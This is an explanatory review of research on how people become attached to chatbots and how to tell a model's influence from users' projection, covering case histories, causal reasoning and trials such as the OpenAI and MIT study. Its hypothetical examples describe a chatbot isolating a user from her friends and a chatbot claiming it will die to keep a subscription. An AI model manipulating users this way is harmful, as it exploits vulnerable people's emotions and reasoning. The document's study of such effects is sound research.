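# Telling Model Manipulation from User Projection in Attachment to Chatbots

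## What it means to separate the model's part from the user's

Chatbots hold conversations in ordinary language, and most now run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of it. People use chatbots for information and help with tasks, but many also confide in them, and some come to see one as a friend or partner. Companies sell apps such as Replika for companionship, but people also form bonds with general-purpose assistants. Researchers have described attachment, grief when a chatbot changes and, in rare cases, delusions that developed alongside heavy use. They disagree about whether the cause is the chatbot's behaviour, a need people bring that almost any responsive program would meet, or a combination of the two.

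A case history shows why this is hard to settle. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a married software developer, aged 30 and with no psychiatric history, who began talking to a chatbot about her marriage. She had a two-year-old who was often ill, a demanding job to return to and a husband she found distant. Over several months her occasional use grew to several hours a day, often late at night. She found the chatbot consistently empathic, and at first her mood improved. Then she noticed how closely its replies matched what she wished her husband would say, and she came to believe that he was secretly writing them. Her suspicions widened into a paranoid psychosis, which faded over some weeks of treatment.

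One explanation is that the chatbot's affirmation, available at any hour, rewarded her for coming back, cut into her sleep and her conversations with her husband, and left a strange idea with little to contradict it. But Treuer and Incze point out that lonely people, and people in the early stages of a psychosis, may seek out AI companionship, in which case heavy use would be a sign of the trouble rather than its cause. They also allow for influence in both directions. Her recovery doesn't show which explanation is right, because her treatment changed several things at once: she took antipsychotic medication, slept again, used the chatbot less and had psychotherapy. The case history also quotes none of the chatbot's replies, so a reader cannot judge whether they encouraged the delusion, resisted it or were merely pleasant.

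### Attachment, projection and manipulation

Attachment to a chatbot is a bond in which a person seeks closeness to the chatbot, turns to it for comfort and is distressed by its loss. The idea goes back to the psychiatrist John Bowlby, whose 1969 definition, as *AI in Psychotherapy* summarises it, also includes feeling safe in the other's presence and using the other as a secure base for exploration. *Human-AI attachment*, a review, reports that some researchers want to hold chatbots to that full definition and object that looser uses of the word depart from it. The software developer plainly sought closeness and comfort, but Treuer and Incze do not record whether she was distressed when she had to cut down.

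Studies tend to have the same kind of gap. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed across five studies with 1,259 participants. The scale covers emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and respectful or moral consideration. Distress at loss is not among these, although Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve when an update alters their companion's personality.

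With measures this partial, reviewers disagree about whether the literature has found attachment at all. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a critical narrative review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* that covers 12 studies. The reviewers accept that people form personally meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, and that involvement varies widely. But they judge that the studies show neither true psychological attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, had already questioned "ChatGPT addiction". The systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* likewise finds that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder.

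Other researchers read the situation differently. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises Julian De Freitas's argument that attachment theory is the right framework for these relationships. UBC Engineering's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* presents conference research from 2026 which suggests that some users develop addictive patterns and that chatbot design may be partly to blame. According to Neuroscience News, the researchers examined 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted or feared they were, and found accounts of anxiety when trying to quit and of harm to work, studies or relationships. The posts are decent evidence that some users feel distress at stopping, but weak evidence of how common it is, since the writers selected themselves, and weaker still of what caused it.

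Some of this disagreement is about labels. The scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* describes work that defines addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment plus difficulty in stopping, so attachment is part of the definition of addiction. The finding of the 12-study review is a reason to use clinical terms carefully, but it doesn't show that no such bonds exist. It also doesn't explain what causes a bond that is too mild or unusual to meet Bowlby's criteria for attachment.

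The user brings a disposition to the conversation, such as loneliness, attachment anxiety (a tendency to worry about being abandoned or unloved), beliefs about AI, or a mental illness. A disposition can lead to projection, which means attributing feelings, intentions or commitment to a chatbot because of one's own needs or expectations, beyond what its behaviour invites. Projection is narrower than anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to anything that is not human. If a chatbot writes that it missed a user and she believes it, she is anthropomorphising but not projecting, because the chatbot's message invited the belief. If it has told her repeatedly that it is software and she still believes it is secretly devoted to her, she is projecting. An observer who has seen only the user's belief can't tell these cases apart.

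On the model's side, relationship-seeking behaviour is anything that invites a bond, such as claims of feeling, self-disclosure and signs of personal investment in the user. Manipulation is influence that exploits or bypasses a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. Because this definition does not mention intent, a researcher can apply it without first deciding whether a language model has intentions.

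### Causing an attachment and manipulating a user

Whether a model caused an attachment is a separate question from whether it manipulated anyone, though people often treat them as one. Four hypothetical users show that the two questions can have different answers.

Suppose Anna's chatbot tells her that her friends will never understand her the way it does. She stops calling them and comes to depend on the chatbot. She would have done neither with a chatbot that didn't say such things, so her chatbot caused her attachment by manipulating her.

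A chatbot teaches Ben Spanish in the evenings for a year. It is patient and accurate, and it reminds him that it is a program whenever the subject comes up. He grows very fond of it, though he would not have become attached to a curter model. The model's behavior caused his attachment, but it is hard to find any manipulation in that behavior.

Carla is devoted to her chatbot and would have been just as devoted to any other. When she tries to cancel her subscription, the chatbot claims that it will die, and she pays for another month. The manipulation changed her spending but did not contribute to her attachment.

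Dev asks a dry assistant about his taxes and reads personal affection into the words "happy to help". He is projecting, because the assistant did nothing to manipulate him and he would have read the same affection into any other assistant's reply.

A test that counts how often a model makes claims like the one about dying in Carla's case measures propensity, which is how often the model shows a behaviour, whether or not the behaviour works. Efficacy is how much the behaviour changes what people believe, feel or do. A model may constantly try guilt on users who aren't affected by it, so a count of manipulative replies is not an estimate of harm. A model that never manipulates, like Ben's, may still change people's lives.

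Dev's case raises a different problem. Whether something is a cause depends on what it is compared with. Dev would have read affection into other assistants too, but not into a paper tax guide, so his assistant made a difference only when compared with the guide.

### Two contrasts and an invented example

For attachment to chatbots, two comparisons do most of the work. The model contrast keeps the user and changes the model: would the software developer have become as attached to a chatbot that was equally useful and less warm? The user contrast keeps the model and changes the user: would a woman with a happier marriage and more sleep have become as attached to the same chatbot? (Legal causation, which courts decide by their own rules, turns on a related comparison.)

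Made-up percentages for the share of users who become heavily attached within a year show how the contrasts fit together. Low-need users have plenty of company, while high-need users are lonely and anxious about attachment. The neutral model is courteous and helpful, and the other model is relationship-seeking.

| Invented example | Neutral model | Relationship-seeking model | Model contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
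| Low-need users | 2% | 4% | 2 points |
| High-need users | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| User contrast | 8 points | 26 points | |

Out of 100 high-need users of the relationship-seeking model, 30 become heavily attached. If the same users had the neutral model instead, 10 would, a drop of 20. If they kept the relationship-seeking model but had low need, 4 would, a drop of 26. These drops are 67% and 87% of the original 30, which add up to well over 100%.

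The arithmetic is correct, but the two figures can't be read as separate shares of blame, because most of these attachments need both a needy user and a model that encourages a relationship. Removing either one prevents them, so each contrast counts them in full. A company that points to its users' vulnerability can cite the 26 points, and a critic of the company can cite the 20, and both would be reporting the results accurately.

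The overlap has a name. An interaction effect is the part of an outcome that appears only when a certain model behaviour meets a certain disposition. Here the relationship-seeking model adds 2 points among low-need users and 20 among high-need users, so the interaction effect is 18 points. The 30 points then break down as follows:

2 (neutral model, low need) + 2 (added by the model alone) + 8 (added by the disposition alone) + 18 (interaction) = 30

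Responsibility for the 18 depends on what each party knew and could have changed, which the numbers don't measure. A developer can usually change a model more easily than a person can overcome loneliness.

The size of an interaction depends on the scale. If the last group's figure had been 20% instead of 30%, the relationship-seeking model would have doubled the rate in both groups. A researcher who compared ratios would then have reported no interaction, while one who compared percentage-point differences would still have found an interaction of 8 points. For questions of harm, differences seem the better choice, since each point is one more person in every hundred.

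Even perfect figures of this kind could not settle an individual case. They imply that at least 20 of the 30 attached users would not have become heavily attached if they had used the neutral model, but not which ones. If the software developer had been one of the 30, we could say only that the model's behaviour probably made the difference.

### Randomisation, confounding and mediation

Researchers can't observe how a person who used one chatbot for a year would have responded to a different one over that same year. Giving one person both models in turn is a poor substitute, because a bond with the first may affect the response to the second. Researchers therefore compare groups, and the reliability of the comparison depends on how people ended up in each group.

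Randomisation means assigning users to models by chance. In a large enough trial, the groups then have about the same mix of lonely and contented people, and are also similar in traits that nobody measured, so a later difference in attachment comes from the model. Suppose the invented population has 1,000 low-need and 1,000 high-need users, and half of each group is randomly assigned to each model. Heavy attachment develops in 17% of users with the relationship-seeking model and 6% of those with the neutral one, so the model's average effect is 11 percentage points.

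Now suppose people choose their own model, and 800 of the high-need users but only 200 of the low-need users pick the relationship-seeking one. The attachment rates become 24.8% and 3.6%. The gap has nearly doubled, to 21.2 points, although neither model has changed. The extra 10 points are confounding, a link between two things that arises because a third affects both. Here, need affects both which chatbot people choose and how likely they are to become attached.

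Comparisons between products can confuse a product's effect with differences between the people who choose it. An article from the HBS AI Institute reports that Replika users rated their relationship with their AI companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. Replika may well create that closeness. But people who download a companion app are looking for a companion, and the two ratings alone don't show how much of the difference comes from what users already wanted.

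An average effect also depends on who is in the trial. If only one user in ten were high-need, the same two models would differ by 3.8 points on average, and a reader who saw only that average would not know that the difference was 20 points for high-need users. Trials therefore need to measure users' dispositions before the first conversation and report results for each group separately.

Mediation concerns the route by which a cause has its effect. A relationship-seeking model might lead users to believe it cares about them, and that belief might lead to attachment. Many surveys look for chains like this. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites work by Huang and Huang in which anthropomorphism and perceived empathy predicted emotional attachment, which in turn predicted addiction to the chatbot. This order is plausible, but if researchers ask all their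 questions on one occasion, the answers fit other orders too. For example, people who already spend hours with a chatbot may come to see empathy in it. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, rated 16 of 22 empirical records on engagement with conversational AI and dependence on it as lower-leverage evidence and the other six as moderate.

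A trial that randomises the model doesn't fully solve this, because it doesn't randomise the belief that links the model to attachment. Suppose an analyst notices that attached users anthropomorphise more and adjusts the results for anthropomorphism measured at the end of the trial. If the model produced attachment by making people anthropomorphise, the adjustment removes the effect under study, and the remainder looks like proof that the attachment came from the users. Because the model can shape users' beliefs during the trial, only beliefs measured beforehand can safely count as disposition.

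The two contrasts also differ in how well experiments can test them. A researcher can assign models at random but can't assign loneliness, an anxious attachment style or a psychotic illness, and it would be wrong to try. These traits also tend to occur with others. Lonely people, for example, may differ from other people in age, health, sleep and money, and any of these could account for part of the 26 points. If the model was assigned at random, the contrasts between models within each group, 20 points and 2, are reliable estimates of the model's effect. The difference between those two figures is a reliable description of who responds more strongly, but it's uncertain whether the reason is need itself or something that accompanies it.

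Researchers can partly work around this. They can change what people believe about a chatbot, or offer some lonely participants help with their loneliness and see whether attachment falls. Each experiment tests a particular change in a person's state, but neither replaces one disposition with another. Researchers can also instruct a language model to play a lonely or a contented person, which lets them assign disposition but means they are no longer studying people.

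### When the user has helped to make the chatbot

The discussion so far has treated the model as constant while users vary. Even a chatbot without memory gives different people different replies, because they write different things, but its response policy (the probability of each kind of reply given the kind of message it has just received) stays the same. Memory makes this policy less constant. When a system carries material from earlier conversations into later ones, two people can send the same message to the same product and get quite different kinds of reply.

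*The User-In-Context Framework*, by the psychologists Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (July 2026), adapts Urie Bronfenbrenner's account of human development, which places a person inside nested surroundings, from immediate settings out to culture. The framework puts the user and the personalised chatbot together at the centre. Around them are the immediate context of use, the links between home, work and other settings, the company's decisions on matters such as pricing and model updates, the wider culture, and the time the two have spent interacting.

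They describe four ways in which a user and a chatbot change each other. Users state preferences through ratings and settings. They also shape the chatbot unintentionally through the topics they pursue, the replies they accept and when they leave. They adapt to it too, learning which phrasings get the answers they want. Eventually routines form, and any departure from them feels significant. On this account, by interaction 500 the user is responding to a version of the chatbot that did not exist at interaction 10 and that their own conduct helped produce.

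Fabes and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that gently questions a user's plan. A young, experienced user, who has had 800 interactions with the chatbot and uses it as a research tool, takes this as a useful check and trusts it more. An older, lonely newcomer to a companion app, after 80 interactions, takes similar pushback as cold rejection. The example illustrates an interaction effect, but it has the same problem as the software developer's case. The two people differ in age, loneliness, experience, product and expectations all at once, so we can't tell which of these mattered. Fabes and colleagues call their framework descriptive, not causal, and say it does not indicate how much of the variation each layer explains.

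They conclude that two participants in the same experimental condition may no longer have equivalent chatbots after hundreds of exchanges. Randomised trials can still compare groups, because chance decided who started with which system. Any difference between the groups is an effect of that assignment, including the effect of how users went on to shape their chatbots. Comparisons within a group, however, are open to the confounding that randomisation removes between groups. If users whose chatbots turned affectionate end up more attached than users whose chatbots stayed formal, the affection may have caused the attachment, or users who wanted affection may have coaxed it out. A single ten-minute session avoids this problem but leaves out nearly all of the relationship.

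The user contrast is affected more, because a chatbot adapts to its user over a few months. In the invented example, some of the 26 points could arise because high-need users draw warmer replies from the same product, and it isn't obvious whether to attribute those points to the user or the model. The user asked for warmth, but the developer built a system that grows warmer when asked and gave it a memory. The effect of memory, at least, can be tested, since Fabes and colleagues themselves class memory as a design choice. A trial could give everyone the same model and randomly assign which users' copies have memory.

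## Experiments that change what people believe about the chatbot

Researchers can leave a chatbot unchanged, rather than giving some copies a memory, and change only what people believe about it. If two groups read the same words and one feels closer to whoever wrote them, the difference can't come from the words. These experiments provide the best evidence for projection, which people have suspected since the first chatbots.

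### ELIZA and the habit of treating machines socially

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program at MIT that held typed conversations by looking for keywords and applying templates. A template might turn any sentence beginning "I am" into a question beginning "How long have you been". Weizenbaum's best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly reflects a patient's remarks back. He chose psychiatry because a psychiatrist can seem to know nothing about the world without seeming stupid. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum wrote that the insight and reasoning people credited to the program were "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

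Weizenbaum recounted in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967) that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. In 1976 he wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Berry and Ciston, 2024). According to IEEE Spectrum, users still felt a sense of intimacy with the program after he explained how it worked.

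This is thin evidence. Someone can want privacy without believing that a program understands her, just as people hide their diaries. Weizenbaum also told new users to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and never step out of the role, so his instructions encouraged some of the projection. Berry and Ciston, who study the program's history, found archive versions of the famous sample dialogue that indicate it was tidied up for print. ELIZA's replies were also not entirely neutral, since in that dialogue it responds to a user's low mood by saying it is sorry, which is a small claim of feeling. Nobody compared it with a version that lacked such lines.

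In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford began to test the idea properly, calling it "computers are social actors". In one experiment, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They rated it more favorably when they answered on that same computer than on a different one or on paper, much as people soften criticism they give in person. The participants were used to computers and denied that they would ever be polite to one. Nass and Youngme Moon later called such responses "mindless", meaning that people apply social habits to a machine without deciding that it deserves them.

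If that is right, correcting someone's beliefs about a chatbot will remove only part of their response to it. The habit also seems to be very common, so it doesn't identify a vulnerable minority, and a developer can rely on users having it.

Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo offered a fuller account in 2007. Their theory gives three factors that determine how much people anthropomorphise:

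- **Elicited agent knowledge** is whatever comes to mind about how agents work. People know humans best, so they reason about an unfamiliar thing by analogy with humans. The theory predicts more of this when the thing looks or acts human, and less when the person knows how it really works.
- **Effectance motivation** is the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings. It predicts more anthropomorphism when something behaves unpredictably, or when a person has a lot riding on what it does next.
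- **Sociality motivation** is the wish for company. It predicts more anthropomorphism in people who lack social contact and less in people who have enough.

Only the third factor in this theory clearly comes from the user, although people sometimes cite the theory as support for projection. A developer decides how human a chatbot sounds and has some control over how predictable it is.

### The same answers under two labels

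In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a partner's words from the effect of what participants believed about the partner, more carefully than anyone had with ELIZA. They recruited 492 university students in Germany, aged 18 to 35, for a 15-minute online exchange based on the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers get to know each other by answering the same questions. Each participant typed an answer and then read the partner's.

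Participants read answers that the researchers had collected in advance from six students in a laboratory and from PaLM 2, a Google language model. The researchers had prompted the model, in one sentence, to invent six 25-year-old students and answer as each of them. A virtual waiting room and random delays made the exchange feel live. Unlike in a real chat, no partner ever reacted to anything a participant wrote, but this meant that participants with the same partner read the same words whatever the researchers had told them.

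In the first study, all 322 participants believed that their partner was human. The study randomly assigned them to receive answers from a person or the model, and to have either small talk or "deep talk" questions, such as one about the participant's most treasured memory. Participants then showed how close they felt by choosing one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles. After deep talk, closeness averaged 4.48 with the AI-written answers and 3.85 with the human ones, a gap of just over a third of a standard deviation. After small talk, the averages were 3.82 with the AI-written answers and 4.33 with the human ones, but that difference was not statistically significant.

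The second study used only deep talk and independently varied the true source of the answers (human or AI) and the label, meaning the source participants were told. It combined the 164 deep-talk participants from the first study with 170 others who were randomly assigned to be told their partner was an AI. About half of these 170 were actually reading a human's answers. Kleinert and colleagues report averages for each label and each source, and the figures for the AI label below are calculated from these.

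| Average closeness after deep talk | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers | 3.85 | about 3.7 |
| AI-written answers | 4.48 | about 3.7 |

Each row compares participants who read the same words but held different beliefs about who wrote them. Averaged over both rows, closeness was 4.17 under the human label and 3.72 under the AI label, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. This label effect includes any effect the belief had on participants' own behaviour. Those who thought they were writing to an AI wrote about 182 words on average rather than 198, and people who wrote less felt less close. Yin, Jia and Wakslak had earlier found something similar when people described an emotional situation and received replies: AI-written replies lost their advantage once readers learned the source.

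People who believed their partner was an AI still came to feel closer to that partner. Their closeness rose by about one point between the start and the end of the exchange, compared with 1.2 points among people who believed their partner was human. No group skipped the exchange, so some of the rise may have come from spending a quarter of an hour writing about their own memories, regardless of who they thought was reading.

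Within each column, participants believed the same thing about who wrote the answers and only the answers differed, so each column is a model contrast with human writers as the comparison. Under the human label, where participants were randomly assigned to read model or human answers, the model's answers scored 0.63 points higher. Kleinert and colleagues think the reason is self-disclosure. On a count of words about the self, emotions and social life, the model's answers scored 38 and the human answers 32, and participants felt closer to partners who scored higher.

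Self-disclosure of this kind is a cause on the model's side. The prompt asked the model to answer personal questions in character, but not to be especially open, and the model invented the treasured memories. Still, the evidence is stronger that the text mattered than that self-disclosure was the reason. The researchers randomised whole sets of answers, only six from each source, and a set that discloses more may also be warmer or better written.

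The paper's full title says the AI's advantage appears "only when labelled as human". The table appears to support this, but the direct test of whether the label changed the advantage was not significant (p = 0.155). With roughly 80 people in each group, the data also fit an advantage that shrinks but doesn't disappear when the AI isn't labelled as human. The researchers also excluded anyone with mental health problems or in psychotherapy, so the results don't show how the people of most concern would respond.

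### Telling people what a chatbot wants

Most chatbot users know they are talking to software, but they differ in what motives they think it has. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 310 people to hear one of three descriptions of a mental health chatbot before trying it: that it had no motives, that it cared about users, or that it would try to deceive them. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those told that it cared believed the description, compared with 44% of those told that it was manipulative.

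In each group, about half the participants talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the rest talked to a version of ELIZA. Participants then rated the chatbot they had used from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | No motives | Manipulative | Caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
| GPT-3: felt a personal connection | 3.04 | 3.08 | 4.00 |
| ELIZA: trustworthy | 1.88 | 2.02 | 1.83 |
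| ELIZA: felt a personal connection | 1.49 | 1.15 | 1.31 |

A sentence or so saying that the chatbot cared raised people's sense of connection to GPT-3 by about a point but had no effect with ELIZA, even though ELIZA's low scores had plenty of room to rise. This looks like an interaction effect, in which the belief increases connection only when the model is capable. The comparison between the two programs is less secure than the comparison between descriptions, because the supplementary tables treat GPT-3 and ELIZA as separate experiments. The ELIZA scores also fit poorly with Weizenbaum's alarm, since people who had grown up with better software felt almost no connection to ELIZA, even when they had just heard that it cared.

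The same tables show how easily confounding can re-enter a randomised experiment. GPT-3 users who were told the chatbot was caring rated it 1.3 points more trustworthy than those told it was manipulative. The gap grows to 2.8 points when the same users are grouped by the motive they ended up believing it had. But the experiment randomised only the description. Someone whose conversation went badly may have decided afterwards that the chatbot was manipulative, in which case the bad conversation explains both the belief and the low rating.

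Pataranutaporn told MIT News that people's beliefs changed their own behaviour and so changed the AI's. Someone who expects care writes warmly, and the model replies warmly. Pataranutaporn and colleagues measured the tone of the messages with two automatic scoring tools. Among GPT-3 users who thought the chatbot manipulative, both the users' and the chatbot's messages became more negative as the conversation went on. The opposite trend among those who thought it caring was much weaker. The chatbot's tone became slightly more positive, but the change was statistically significant on only one of the two tools, and the users' tone did not become more positive. Here again, people are grouped by what they came to believe. Scientific American reports that the effect was absent with the rule-based chatbot.

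If the loop is real, the GPT-3 experiment measures a broader effect than Kleinert's did. A description could affect people's ratings by changing how they read the replies, and also by leading them to draw out different replies.

### Wanting company

Both of these experiments lasted an hour or less, and neither was designed to test whether people who want company respond differently. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) addressed both limitations in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play *New York Times* word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 finished.

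The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. The Replika group reported more desire for company on days 7 and 14, but the difference was gone by day 21. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of those in the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey had kept chatting, while 62% of the word-game group had kept playing. So three weeks of using Replika doesn't seem to make the average paid volunteer dependent on it. But a trial of this size has a good chance of detecting only effects of nearly half a standard deviation or more, and people who seek out a companion app may respond more strongly than people who were assigned one.

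People who wanted company on day 1 later anthropomorphised Replika more (a correlation of 0.40), but people who were lonely on day 1 did not (0.03). This supports the third factor in Epley's theory if that factor is wanting contact, which some lonely people have given up on. Replika can't have produced the desire for company, since the researchers measured it before anyone had used the app. The researchers could not assign that desire at random, but they cite an experiment by Eyssel and Reich that comes closer to randomising the user's state. In that experiment, people who wrote about a time they had felt lonely anthropomorphised a robot more.

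Guingrich and Graziano then fitted a mediation model in which desire for company leads people to anthropomorphise the chatbot, and anthropomorphism leads them to report that it has affected their relationships. In this model, anthropomorphism accounts for about 57% of the association between desire for company and reported effects. The trial's randomisation does not support this estimate, because the calculation uses only the 78 people in the Replika group, and their desire for company and how human they found the chatbot were not randomly assigned. They also rated the chatbot's humanness and its effects in the same surveys, so a few enjoyable conversations could have raised both ratings.

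The control group adds a reason for doubt, because people who attributed more mental states to the word games also reported that the games had larger effects on their relationships. The coefficient was 0.31, nearly the same as the 0.30 for Replika. It seems unlikely that seeing a mind in a word game changed anyone's relationships. A general tendency to choose high numbers on questionnaires would explain the link in both groups. It would not so easily explain why desire for company predicted anthropomorphism of Replika but not of the games, and this first step of the model is better supported than the second.

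### Changing the chatbot's manner instead

Testing the second half requires randomising how human the chatbot seems. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. One treatment gave the chatbot a human name and emoji, an informal tone and replies of varying speed and length. The other made it warm and empathetic and had it ask social follow-up questions. Some participants got both, some got one, and some got a plain, factual version with a robot emoji.

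The version with both treatments scored 0.39 points higher for humanlikeness on a five-point scale than the plain version, and each treatment alone added about 0.2 points. So anthropomorphism varies with the user's wish for company, and it also rises when a developer rewrites the chatbot's instructions. Projection can't explain that rise, because participants were randomly assigned to versions.

The increase had modest effects. In a game played for real money, participants entrusted practically the same amount to the most and the least humanlike versions, which shows that a chatbot can seem more human without people trusting it more. Participants sent more messages to the humanlike one, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but did not think it more intelligent or more conscious. These were single conversations about harmless topics such as food, so they can't rule out an effect on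 attachment over months.

The averages may hide differences between countries. Brazilian participants were more likely to see the humanlike chatbot as a friend and want to use it again. In Japan, the version with the human name and informal style, but without the added warmth, made participants less likely to do either. Each version had about 100 participants per country, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. They write that humanlike design raised anthropomorphism in every country sampled, but the increase in perceived humanlikeness from the combined treatment was significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States.

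Their earlier survey of 1,100 people in ten countries casts some doubt on how researchers measure anthropomorphism. In response to a questionnaire, 75% rated the chatbot as conscious, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness when describing in their own words what had made it seem human or not. They talked about how the conversation flowed, whether the chatbot understood their point of view and how fast it replied. A rating scale may therefore create some of the belief it measures, and developers control most of what people notice unprompted.

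### Who supplies the belief

A label experiment can show that belief matters when the words stay the same. It doesn't justify attributing the label's effect to the user, or the closeness that remains under an AI label to the developer. That remaining closeness includes social habits that people bring to any responsive machine, and perhaps the effect of talking about oneself.

The effect of the label shouldn't automatically be attributed to the user, because someone else may have supplied the belief. The researchers did so in these experiments, and outside the laboratory a company often does, through the chatbot's name, picture and advertising. Suppose a company promotes its app as a companion that cares, and its users then feel one point more connected to it, as the GPT-3 users did. The company helped cause that increase even if its model is identical to a competitor's. It would have had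 much less to do with the increase if users had got the idea from films or from wanting it to be true. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, because it would measure the same increase in both.

Label experiments also can't show how people would respond to behaviour that the experiments don't include. Kleinert's participants read pleasant answers from invented students, and a label might matter more or less if the chatbot claimed to miss its user. To find out, researchers have to change the behaviour itself. A UK trial has since done this by varying how much a model seeks a relationship, and researchers can do it more cheaply with simulated users who all have the same traits.

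For a developer, the most practical finding may be that labeling a chatbot as an AI has a limited effect. The label is honest and easy to add, and the German experiment suggests that it reduces closeness somewhat. But participants who were told they were talking to an AI still felt closer to their partner after 15 minutes than at the start.

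## The OpenAI and MIT trial of assigned chatbots and chosen use

Attachment to a chatbot may take weeks to form, so a fifteen-minute session is a poor way to study it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) followed 981 adults in the United States who exchanged over 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned each person one of three modes: typed text, a "neutral" voice instructed to be professional and emotionally distant, or an "engaging" voice with a more engaging personality than ChatGPT's default.

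The researchers also assigned the type of conversation. Some participants received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others received an impersonal one, such as whether remote work makes companies less productive, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. Combining the three modes with the three conversation types made nine groups. Participants earned $100 for using their account at least five minutes a day and could use it as much as they wanted beyond that.

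Questionnaires measured four outcomes: loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which covers preoccupation, loss of control and withdrawal symptoms. The dependence and problematic-use scales come closest to measuring attachment, since they cover longing for the chatbot and distress at going without it.

### No detectable effect of the assigned version

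In the current version of the paper, neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a statistically significant effect on any of the four outcomes. Fang and colleagues had reported several effects in the first version, released in March 2025. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) summarises them. In that first version, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users and had less problematic use. People given personal topics were lonelier but less dependent than people who could choose any topic. Among those who spent a long time with the chatbot, users of the neutral voice socialised less than text users and had more problematic use.

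These comparisons took into account how long each person had used the chatbot, which is a weakness because participants chose their hours after the researchers had assigned the mode. Suppose many kinds of people would talk to the engaging voice for half an hour a day, but only quite isolated people would talk that long to the neutral one. Among half-hour users, those assigned the neutral voice would then be worse off, even if neither voice affected anyone's well-being. The early result for heavy users of the neutral voice fits this pattern, although real harm from that voice would look the same. Comparing the full randomly assigned groups, regardless of hours of use, avoids the problem.

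Anyone who cites the trial as evidence for a benefit of voice is relying on the paper's first version. A research repository at Stanford still lists Fang and colleagues' trial under its original title and abstract. Journalists also reported the links with heavy use as effects of it. Gizmodo's headline, one of several in MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being in ChatGPT*, was "Lonely People Are Even Sadder After Using Chatbots, Research Finds".

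However, participants were less lonely on average at the end than at the start, and those who began with high loneliness scores tended to finish with lower ones. This doesn't show that ChatGPT helped them, because every group used it, so there was no comparison group without it. Extreme scores also tend to move back towards the average when people answer the same questions again (regression to the mean).

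### How much the null result rules out

A trial can miss an effect because its groups are too small. The group sizes alone are enough to estimate roughly how small an effect this trial could detect, measured in standard deviations of the outcome.

| Comparison | People | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| One mode against another, all conversation types together | about 327 against 327 | 0.22 |
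| One of the nine groups against another | about 109 against 109 | 0.38 |
| Whether the gap between two modes depends on the type of conversation | four groups of about 109 | 0.54 |

Adjusting for people's starting scores would improve these figures somewhat. The trial had a good chance of detecting a moderate difference between voice and text, but even with that adjustment it had a poor chance of detecting that a particular voice was harmful only in personal conversations.

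The trial could also have missed a large effect on a few people. If the engaging voice had raised dependence by one standard deviation in one participant out of ten and had no effect on the others, the average would have risen by only a tenth of a standard deviation, which a comparison of this size would usually miss. An interaction between a model's behaviour and a less common disposition would produce this kind of pattern.

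Dropout adds some uncertainty. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, and fewer than two in five completed the study. The smallest of the nine groups still had 99 people at the end, so no version of the chatbot seems to have driven away unusually many people. But those who left may have included the people who reacted most strongly, whether they disliked the chatbot or became uneasy about how much they liked it.

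Phang and colleagues used a language model to check the conversations for affective cues, meaning signs of emotion such as expressions of affection. The engaging voice produced more of these cues than the neutral voice, as intended, but the text version produced the most. The text and voice versions therefore differed in warmth as well as medium, so the text group was not an emotionally plain control. Comparing the engaging voice with the neutral voice is a cleaner test, and the participants' own messages showed no clear difference in emotion between those two groups.

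Participants could make the conditions even less distinct. Those assigned a voice could type instead, and everyone had ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, which let them bring the assigned version closer to their own taste.

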